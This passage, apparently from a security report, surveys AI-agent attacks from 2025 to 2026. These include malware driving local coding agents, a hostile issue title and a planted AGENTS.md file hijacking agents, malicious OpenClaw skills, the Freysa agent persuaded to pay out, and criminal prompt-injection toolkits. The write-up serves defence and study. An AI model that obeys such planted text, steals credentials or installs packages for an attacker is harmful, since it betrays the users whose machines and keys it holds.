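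The eight cases below, from July 2025 to October 2026, meet the standard, though there are surely others. In some, malware already running on a computer used an AI agent as a tool. In others, attackers used text to deceive the agent. A few attackers used only the agent's name, to get people to install a fake or altered product.

### Malware that used agents as tools

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor VS Code. An outsider added malicious code to the extension's public source code on 13 July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that the attacker used an access key in Amazon's build system that had overly broad permissions. Amazon's automated process then included the malicious code in version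 1.84.0.

The planted code was meant to start Amazon's own command-line agent with a prompt to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). The extension had nearly a million installs across all versions. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. AWS replaced the key, withdrew the altered version and released a clean one, 1.85.0.

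CyberInsider reports that the attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater". That may have been the motive, since the code had no obvious way to make money. But the code reached customers, and only a mistake kept it from running.

The next attack targeted things that criminals can sell. Nx is a tool for building software, and programmers install it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) report in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that Nx is downloaded 4.6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions that were available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems. The malicious versions stole cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and the keys that programmers use to publish their own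 software. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports the theft of thousands of developers' credentials.

If people downloaded Nx at an even rate all week, they would download it about 140,000 times in five hours, although many of those downloads would be of older versions.

The malware also checked whether the machine had a command-line agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it found one, it used the agent to look for files worth stealing. This may have saved the attacker some work, since an agent can judge which files look valuable without a complete list. But it gave the attacker no new access, because the malware was already running with the programmer's permissions and could have searched the disk itself.

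Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and data theft, while Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first. Six weeks earlier, the attacker behind the Amazon Q code had tried to use a local agent for destruction rather than theft, but the attempt failed.

In both attacks, the malware gave the agent a task as if it were the user. Neither was a prompt injection in the usual sense, because there was no genuine request for the hostile text to displace. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails would not have helped, but the model could still have refused because the request itself was harmful, so these cases are closer to jailbreaks.

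The attacker got into Nx through an ordinary programming error. According to Nx's post-mortem, the project automatically checked the titles of pull requests, and a title could run as a command. The maintainers had received a report of this flaw. In an advisory reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, they say they understood the flaw but not how it could expose secrets, because the check itself had access to none. They removed the flaw from the main version of the project on 22 August, but Socket, another security vendor, reports that attackers could still exploit it through an outdated copy. The malicious packages appeared on 26 August. The maintainers suspended all automated publishing and outside contributors' access while they investigated, and GitHub took leaked repositories offline.

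### Text that deceived agents

Almost six months after the Nx attack, an attacker probably also used a title to get into Cline, an open-source coding agent, this time by way of a language model. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the problem to 21 December 2025, when the developers set up Claude to sort issues filed on GitHub. Anyone could file an issue, and Claude could run commands while sorting them. Claude had no permission to change Cline's code, but its job shared temporary storage with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who took over the sorting job could use that storage to reach the keys for publishing software.

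The researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and got no response. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable jobs and begun to replace its keys. It then deleted the wrong npm key, so the exposed one stayed active, although npm's management page showed no active keys. On 17 February somebody used the exposed key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

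The altered version was identical to the previous release except that it installed OpenClaw, a personal assistant. It was available for about eight hours. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline compared every release from the period with its source code and found no other unauthorised version and no theft of user data.

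Cline also describes OpenClaw as a legitimate program that poses no security risk. That understates the risk, because people now had an agent on their computers that they had never chosen to install. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose a well-known program. The attacker could have used the same key to publish something like the Nx malware.

The evidence that this began with a prompt injection is strong but indirect. Cline explains what a hostile issue title could have done and blames the same weakness for exposing the key, but it doesn't identify the issue that exposed it. According to Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan says he did not test the attack on Cline's own repository. But he found signs of a compromise in the nightly jobs, so somebody else had probably used the flaw before he published it.

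Cline has since removed the AI sorting and no longer keeps long-lived npm keys. Its developers now say that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

In October 2026, Forever Security's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious package called function-color, according to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October. Forever sells protection for such computers. Researchers had already identified the package as part of a malicious campaign that had escaped notice for about two years. An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, which looked like ordinary engineering notes, had deceived the agent into trying to install it. Such files hold standing instructions that coding agents read automatically when they start work in the same folder.

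The researchers ran the same file with OpenAI's Codex on an isolated machine, and the attack worked from start to finish. Similar files also hijacked Claude Code. The researchers then showed that a website could save such a file in a visitor's Downloads folder without the visitor's approval.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) confirms that a planted file steered an agent on a customer's machine. Nobody knows how the file got there, as Forever Security acknowledges. The article's full title describes attackers planting these files "From the Web", but the article presents that route only as a demonstration.

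Forever Security also found that about half its customers had run a coding agent in a Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, and a company may count even if only one employee did this, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people are at risk. The article's executive summary overstates the risk by describing everyone who uses both an assistant and a browser as exposed, because the agent also has to start in a folder such as Downloads. David advises people never to start one there or in any other folder they don't control.

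Forever Security says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent is supposed to follow these files. But the developers could at least make agents ask before following instructions in a folder that fills up with other people's files.

Attackers have used skills on a larger scale. In early 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc put large numbers of malicious skills on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. The skills' instructions led agents to fetch and run a program that stole browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets, as Trent recounts. This fits the definition of prompt injection even though users had installed the skills themselves, because the agents served the attackers at their users' expense.

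The antivirus vendor ESET has published the broadest count of such skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories, so its figures cover more than ClawHub.

| ESET's classification | Start of the first half of 2026 | End of the first half of 2026 | Share of 900,000 at the end |
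|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | About 10,000 | Over 25,000 | About 2.8% |
| Malicious | About 600 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |

The number of malicious skills grew about fivefold in six months. Part of that increase may only reflect the growth of the registries, since the report gives no total for the start of the period. Some of the skills are tools that criminals offer to one another rather than traps for ordinary users. The count is of files, so it doesn't measure how many people installed one.

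Other counts differ widely. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 (about 0.16 per cent) as malicious, more than half of them from a single attacker. He also cites a Snyk study in which 13.4 per cent of skills had at least one critical problem. That rate is more than 80 times higher, but Snyk also counted passwords that careless authors had left in their own skills.

### Freysa's invitation

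No agent handed over money in any of these cases. The best-known payout, by an agent called Freysa in November 2024, doesn't meet this section's standard because the organisers had invited people to attack. They gave the agent a cryptocurrency wallet, instructed it never to release the contents, and charged the public a fee for each message that tried to persuade it to do so. After hundreds of failed attempts, one participant persuaded it to pay out about $47,000.

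The contest still shows that someone can persuade an agent to hand over real money without a stolen password, even when the agent has explicit orders to keep it. Cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse, so a thief who tricked such an agent could do without the money mules that, according to Herley, bank fraud depends on.

A criminal would have more trouble finding a target than Freysa's players did. Freysa's organisers advertised how much money the agent held and assured everyone that it could pay it out. Most owners of agents that can spend money don't publish the balance, and they would probably intervene long before the hundredth attempt.

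### Fake and altered agent products

Attackers can also exploit the popularity of agents without deceiving one. On 29 October 2026, an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, reports that the copy was there from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, about eleven hours, and affected at most 5,000 users.

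The extension sent the attacker details of the user's computer and tried to set up permanent access. On most machines it failed to set up that access, partly because the attacker's code had errors and partly because the extension lacked administrator rights. It still left behind the attacker's login key and programs that kept trying to connect, so uninstalling it was not enough. Cursor removed the extension, shut the marketplace while it checked the others, published clean-up programs, and got the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline.

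Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, gave a fuller explanation. It traces the attack to a storage key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for it. Cursor says that Fireworks exposed the key. The attacker used it to copy records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor's settings allowed the company to use for training. A few of these records contained passwords and keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used those to get into some of Cursor's business software, take archived source code and customer support data, and find the credential that gave access to the marketplace.

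Unusually, this attack did not require any model to follow the attacker's instructions. An agent's records can contain whatever passes through its sessions, including its users' keys. According to Cursor, session records leaked for fewer than 0.05 per cent of users, and fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers had keys in those records. The leak was still enough to start a chain of thefts that ended with an altered extension on other people's computers.

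The update also corrected the first notice, which had named only one of the two altered versions of the extension. It clarified that the attacker had put the malicious copies directly into Cursor's own store, so they were never in Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions. There was no flaw in Anthropic's product. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November and blocked the attempt.

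Pluto Security (2026), a vendor, linked 58 extension versions published on Open VSX between 26 and 30 June to one campaign. It found direct signs of the malicious code in 43 of them, while the other 15 only matched the campaign's pattern. Some used names connected with Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Cline as bait, but others posed as ordinary programming utilities.

One case doesn't fit any of the three kinds, because the agent misled its user. Trent describes an intrusion that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in September 2026. An attacker took over an active session of a coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious package from PyPI, Python's public package registry. Once installed, the package stole source code and access keys. The attacker then released a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 100 of the company's internal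 repositories and into a package published under the company's name.

Trent says the attacker needed only to control the assistant's suggestions, without any exotic exploit of the model. It is unclear from this whether the takeover began with hostile text or something else, such as a stolen login. Malware from the same family has also altered the settings of coding tools, which can let it persist after the package that delivered it is removed.

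### How many attacks needed prompt injection

| Case | Date | Prompt injection needed? | Reach | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | July 2025 | No | One version of an extension with nearly a million installs | Code failed to run |
| Nx | August 2025 | No | Available for just over five hours | Thousands of credentials stolen |
| ClawHavoc skills | Early 2026 | Yes | Large numbers of skills | Agents directed to password-stealing software |
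| Cline | February 2026 | Very probably | About 4,000 downloads | Unwanted installation of OpenClaw |
| Open VSX extensions | June 2026 | No | 58 versions | Malicious code found in 43 |
| Software company | Reported September 2026 | Unclear | About 100 repositories | Source code and keys stolen |
| Forever Security's customer | Reported October 2026 | Yes | One machine | Blocked before the code ran |
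| Claude Code extension in Cursor | October 2026 | No | At most 5,000 users | Computer details sent; back door mostly failed |

Three of the eight attacks needed prompt injection, if Cline's account of its weakness is right. Four were ordinary supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software that others install. The intrusion at the software company could be either. The Amazon Q attack fits two of the three kinds, because an altered agent product carried code that then called an agent, but it needed no prompt injection either way.

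The two groups are less separate than they appear from the count, because all eight cases involved malicious or altered software offered for others to install. In the three that used prompt injection, attackers used hostile text to reach that software or the keys for publishing it. For example, the agent in the Downloads case was about to install a malicious package that people had been installing for two years. Attackers seem to have applied methods they already knew to agents, which fits the expectation that old methods survive wherever they still work.

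Nobody has shown that prompt injection was necessary in the attacks on Nx and the software company, the two cases where investigators documented large losses. That doesn't show it is harmless. Two of the three attacks that used it did little damage because a security product intervened or because the attacker installed a harmless program, and ClawHavoc's victims are hard to count.

The sample is also skewed toward attacks that become public. Package registries keep public records, and a company that has distributed a malicious update has to warn its customers. Stealing a few emails through an assistant would produce neither a public record nor a warning. These eight cases are therefore good evidence that attackers tamper with developers' software, but we can't conclude from them that attackers leave mail assistants alone.

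### From demonstration to real use

Attackers rarely copy an earlier demonstration exactly, so matching attacks to demonstrations takes some judgement. The table pairs each attack with the closest earlier demonstration of the same idea. The dates of real use are for the first documented case, so the true delays may be shorter.

| Real attack | Capability it used | Closest earlier demonstration | Delay after demonstration |
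|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 | Hostile tool descriptions, April 2025 | About 10 months |
| Cline, February 2026 | An agent that sorted public issues, from 21 December 2025 | Hostile GitHub issue, May 2025 | About 9 months |
| Forever Security's customer, October 2026 | Codex in the terminal, first released in April 2025 | Hostile project text that changed Copilot's settings, August 2025 | About 14 months |

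Real attacks appeared roughly nine to fourteen months after the general idea did. That is close to the seven months between the first macro virus demonstration and Concept, and shorter than the two years or so before the first isolated cases of SQL injection. Criminals took nine years to use SQL injection for theft on the scale of Heartland, but that comparison is less fair because none of the three has yet led to documented losses on anything like that scale.

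The altered Cline package appeared 58 days after Cline introduced the vulnerable job and 8 days after Khan described it in public. The attacker may not have learned the method from him, since the key could have been stolen earlier, but someone was ready to use a working key by the time the case became well known. Khan had waited 39 days for an answer before publishing, and his publication got the flaw fixed. Users would have been safe on 17 February if Cline had deleted the right key.

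The two attacks in which malware called on an agent came before published demonstrations, the reverse of the expected order. When the Nx malware struck, Gemini CLI, one of the agents it looked for, had been available for only 62 days, and StepSecurity knew of no earlier documented case of such theft. Rehberger published demonstrations against Amazon Q in August, a month after the real attack, and they concerned a different weakness, in which hostile text in a file could make the assistant run commands. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged these demonstrations that October.

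Two cases, one of which failed, fall short of the regular use that would count against the prediction that researchers demonstrate attacks first, but they do suggest that the prediction has a limit. Researchers look for flaws that a developer can fix, because finding them brings rewards, a CVE and publicity. A program that runs with the user's permissions and prompts the user's own agent for help exploits no such flaw, so researchers had less reason to demonstrate it before somebody tried it.

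## Criminal markets and threat-intelligence reports

A list of confirmed attacks includes only attacks that were carried out and noticed. Analysts looking for earlier signs of attacks read the online forums where criminals buy, sell and recruit. They also study break-ins that their companies investigate and accounts that attackers open with AI providers. These sources show what attackers want and attempt, including much that never harms anyone.

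### How analysts read a forum

Many criminal forums are closed, so a newcomer must be invited, pay a fee or get the approval of existing members. Analysts usually join under an assumed identity and then mostly read. They record what is for sale, the price and how other members respond.

*AI in the underground*, a study of posts up to April 2026 by Sophos, which sells security products, shows how analysts judge sellers. One seller had written more than 400 posts in about four years and received more than 600 positive reactions. Another had faced complaints in the forum's arbitration section, though the parties seemed to have settled them all. Criminals need a system of reactions and arbitration because a cheated buyer can't go to the police.

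A good reputation is weak evidence of a particular product's quality. Two new sellers of access to AI models quickly won endorsements, and analysts often can't tell whether such praise comes from a customer or a friend. One forum administrator, whose position made his posts more credible, described a tool in almost the same words as a public post on X from the day before.

Sophos did not check whether the tools worked, and it warns that sellers use AI as a marketing label. One seller offered a well-known hacking program with an added connection to a language model, which made the program more convenient but gave it few new abilities.

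An advertisement is evidence that somebody has something to sell and expects to find buyers. It doesn't show that the product works or that anyone has used it against a victim. A lack of advertisements is also weak evidence, because criminals with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Tools for attacking agents

In July 2026 the email security vendor Proofpoint reported that criminals were developing and selling tools for indirect prompt injection. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The tools produced hostile emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, so they targeted assistants that read a user's mail, documents and calendar, and agents that browse the web. Criminals were also planning to put hostile text in online advertisements, which could carry it onto other people's websites.

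All the samples Proofpoint published were attempts to steal files, passwords or other data. On the public web, by contrast, Khodayari and colleagues had found only 13 attempts to steal data among 15,387 instructions. The difference fits the prediction that attackers would turn to theft as agents gained access to more valuable things, although the evidence here is of attackers' intentions and products.

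Proofpoint calls the techniques "still experimental" and doubts that one of the PDF samples would work on an agent as intended. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) also notes that nobody knows how consistently agents would follow the hidden text. Proofpoint identified no victims and gave no sales figures.

At the $5 per success used in the earlier example, 30 successes would pay for a month's subscription, which suggests that the cost of producing hostile text isn't what holds criminals back. They would probably have more trouble reaching agents with the right permissions and selling what those agents leaked.

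Some of the techniques that Proofpoint describes as novel were new only to the criminal market. Zenity had demonstrated an attack through calendar invitations in August 2024, and *Invitation Is All You Need* followed a year later. EchoLeak, which arrived by email, became public in June 2025. The tools were on sale 11 to 23 months after these demonstrations. The shorter end of that range is close to the 9 to 14 months between earlier demonstrations and the confirmed prompt-injection attacks. But selling a tool is an earlier stage than using it in an attack, and sellers may have been active for some time before Proofpoint noticed them.

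Criminals still targeted mainly people. Proofpoint found a smaller shift toward attacking AI systems than many security leaders had expected. It speculated that criminals had too little incentive to change while deceiving people worked so well. Proofpoint also sells protection against ordinary phishing, so it has little to gain from playing down either threat.

The report gave only one concrete example of indirect prompt injection in the wild, Unit 42's case of the advertiser who tried to deceive an AI reviewer. It didn't mention the ClawHavoc skills or the attack on Cline, both from earlier in 2026, so its description of the field as still dominated by research fits mail assistants better than coding agents.

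### What criminals are hiring for

Since 1 January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum members offering to hire or partner with specialists who can use AI for them. People who had recruited programmers and experts in deception were now advertising for prompt engineers. Some of these posts may be scams, but a genuine one is better evidence of demand than a seller's boast, because the recruiter is offering to spend money.

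It also suggests the skills are scarce. Members asked one another for help with basics such as getting access to a model and setting it up, and only a limited number were using generative AI in their tools for deceiving people. Some worried that AI would take work from those who write malware by hand. To encourage experiments, one member ran competitions and offered $50 for useful programs.

Most of this activity involved criminals using AI themselves, for example to write malware, make convincing phone calls or get past a chatbot's safeguards. Almost none of Sophos' examples involved taking over somebody else's agent. The increase in recruitment is evidence that criminals want to use AI, but it is not much evidence about whether they want to attack agents.

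### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, has one part on AI as a tool for attackers and another on AI as a target. Its evidence comes from break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant business, misuse of Gemini and the group's own research. This evidence is closer to actual attacks than forum posts are, but Google has the clearest view of attackers who use Gemini and victims who hire Mandiant.

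Attackers most often used AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. In the most striking exception, a group of criminals planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration program. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. The attack code read like a textbook and included an invented severity score. Google said this was the first time it had identified an attacker with an exploit it believed was developed with AI, and that its discovery may have prevented the attack.

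Some attackers also used agents of their own. A group with suspected links to China used them with little human supervision to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company.

The attacks on AI systems that Google describes used older methods. In early 2026, attackers tampered with the software around the leading models, for example by publishing malicious skills for OpenClaw or altering packages that connect programs to AI services. Google found that they had made no breakthrough in bypassing the "core security logic" of the models themselves.

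One such package was LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from several companies. In late March 2026, a criminal group claimed responsibility for compromising it and several other software projects. The group stole passwords and keys from the systems victims used to build software, and made money from these credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Mandiant responded to many break-ins connected with the campaign.

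This case shows how attackers can make money from access to AI software. There was already a market for keys to a company's systems, so they didn't have to find buyers for an unfamiliar kind of stolen data. They also didn't need to make a model follow malicious instructions.

Google's finding about the leading models describes what attackers had achieved and doesn't measure how well the models resist attacks. Google sells one of those models, and an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worst in the public competition described earlier.

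ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, has since begun scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, and approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it based on the result. The scans should stop many crude attacks, though the filters tested in Skill-Inject missed some attacks and flagged some harmless skills.

Some incidents belong in both parts of such a report. The Nx malware, for instance, used an AI agent as a tool, but the agent was the victim's own. A reader who adds up "AI attacks" from several sources may count the same incident twice, or combine agent hijackings with cases where criminals used a chatbot to improve their spelling.

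### Text aimed at the defenders' AI

Security analysts increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, which gives malware authors another AI system to deceive. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) describes Mac malware that contained text meant to make an AI-assisted analysis stop or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS, the research group of a security vendor, linked the malware to North Korea with high confidence. It reported no evidence that the text had misled any AI tool.

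*North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the malware as manipulating AI tools and thereby "enabling data theft and system compromise". The malware could steal data whether or not anyone analysed it with AI, so this wording, which the entry labels as AI-generated, presents an attempt to manipulate AI tools as a successful one.

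The technique of putting text in malware to disrupt AI analysis predates Macos.Gaslight. SentinelLABS credits Check Point with first describing it publicly, in 2025, from a proof of concept for Windows. Later malware that spread through software packages also carried such text, and leaked code from the Shai-Hulud worm contained text meant to stop Claude Code from examining it. The technique therefore went from a proof of concept to malware built for real attacks in at most about a year and a half.

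Malware authors have several reasons to be early in trying text that disrupts AI analysis. They have already written the malware, and adding some text takes almost no extra work. The text doesn't have to direct an agent through a series of actions, because stopping the analysis halfway may be enough. Malware authors also don't need a new way to make money, since they still profit from whatever the malware steals. Phishing emails written to get past AI filters have the same advantages.

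But the text can also reveal the malware. An ordinary program doesn't need messages for an AI analyst, so a defender who finds some has good reason to be suspicious. Defenders can also treat an unexplained refusal by their tool as a warning and pass the file to a person. SentinelLABS recommends treating everything inside a suspicious file as hostile data and keeping it away from the model where necessary.

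### Old weaknesses, found faster

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC's post, describes attackers using agents against ordinary computer systems. They used software that others had written for authorised security testing. In this software, a model plans an attack, runs the tools and decides what to try next.

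*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers' AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. According to the NCSC, good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

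*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the weaknesses included default passwords, missing login checks and keys that programmers had left in their code by mistake. The consequences ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems. One testing tool that had become popular with attackers reportedly played a part in an October intrusion at the European Commission.

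Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security vendor CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that let agents make some of their decisions. In one example from CrowdStrike, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in, without explaining how. In 90 minutes the agent found and exploited a flaw using SQL injection, a technique first discussed publicly by Forristal nearly 28 years earlier.

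The size of the increase is uncertain because the coverage of the NCSC's post doesn't give the number of attacks. The agents also produce a lot of suspicious traffic, which helps defenders detect them and may make their share of all attacks look larger than it is. The NCSC warned that future tools might produce less of it.

On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described an increase that had begun in September. Both accounts can be true because the autumn attackers were mostly exploiting old weaknesses rather than the flaws that AI had recently helped to uncover.

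The NCSC predicted in 2025 that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors", and this forecast has held up well. Google reached a similar view in the November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of agents. John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google Threat Intelligence Group, said the attacks did not rely on "groundbreaking methods" but exploited unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale (Mancini, 2026, in *Google*).

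Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted its own defensive products alongside the warning. It said that agents could study a software update, work out which flaw it fixed and build an attack "without human involvement". Yet the threat level it declared still involved at least one human operator, so people were apparently handing over parts of the work while keeping some control.

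Attackers have thus been quicker to use agents than to attack them. This fits the earlier argument that falling costs may simply bring more of the older crimes. Criminals could also use cheap agents to write and test hostile text aimed at other people's agents, but the autumn attacks that the NCSC described were not of that kind.

The NCSC's judgement that nothing was novel applies to the cheap models and resold access that attackers had in autumn 2026. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaws. Criminals with models that capable would depend less on default passwords and other people's forgotten keys.
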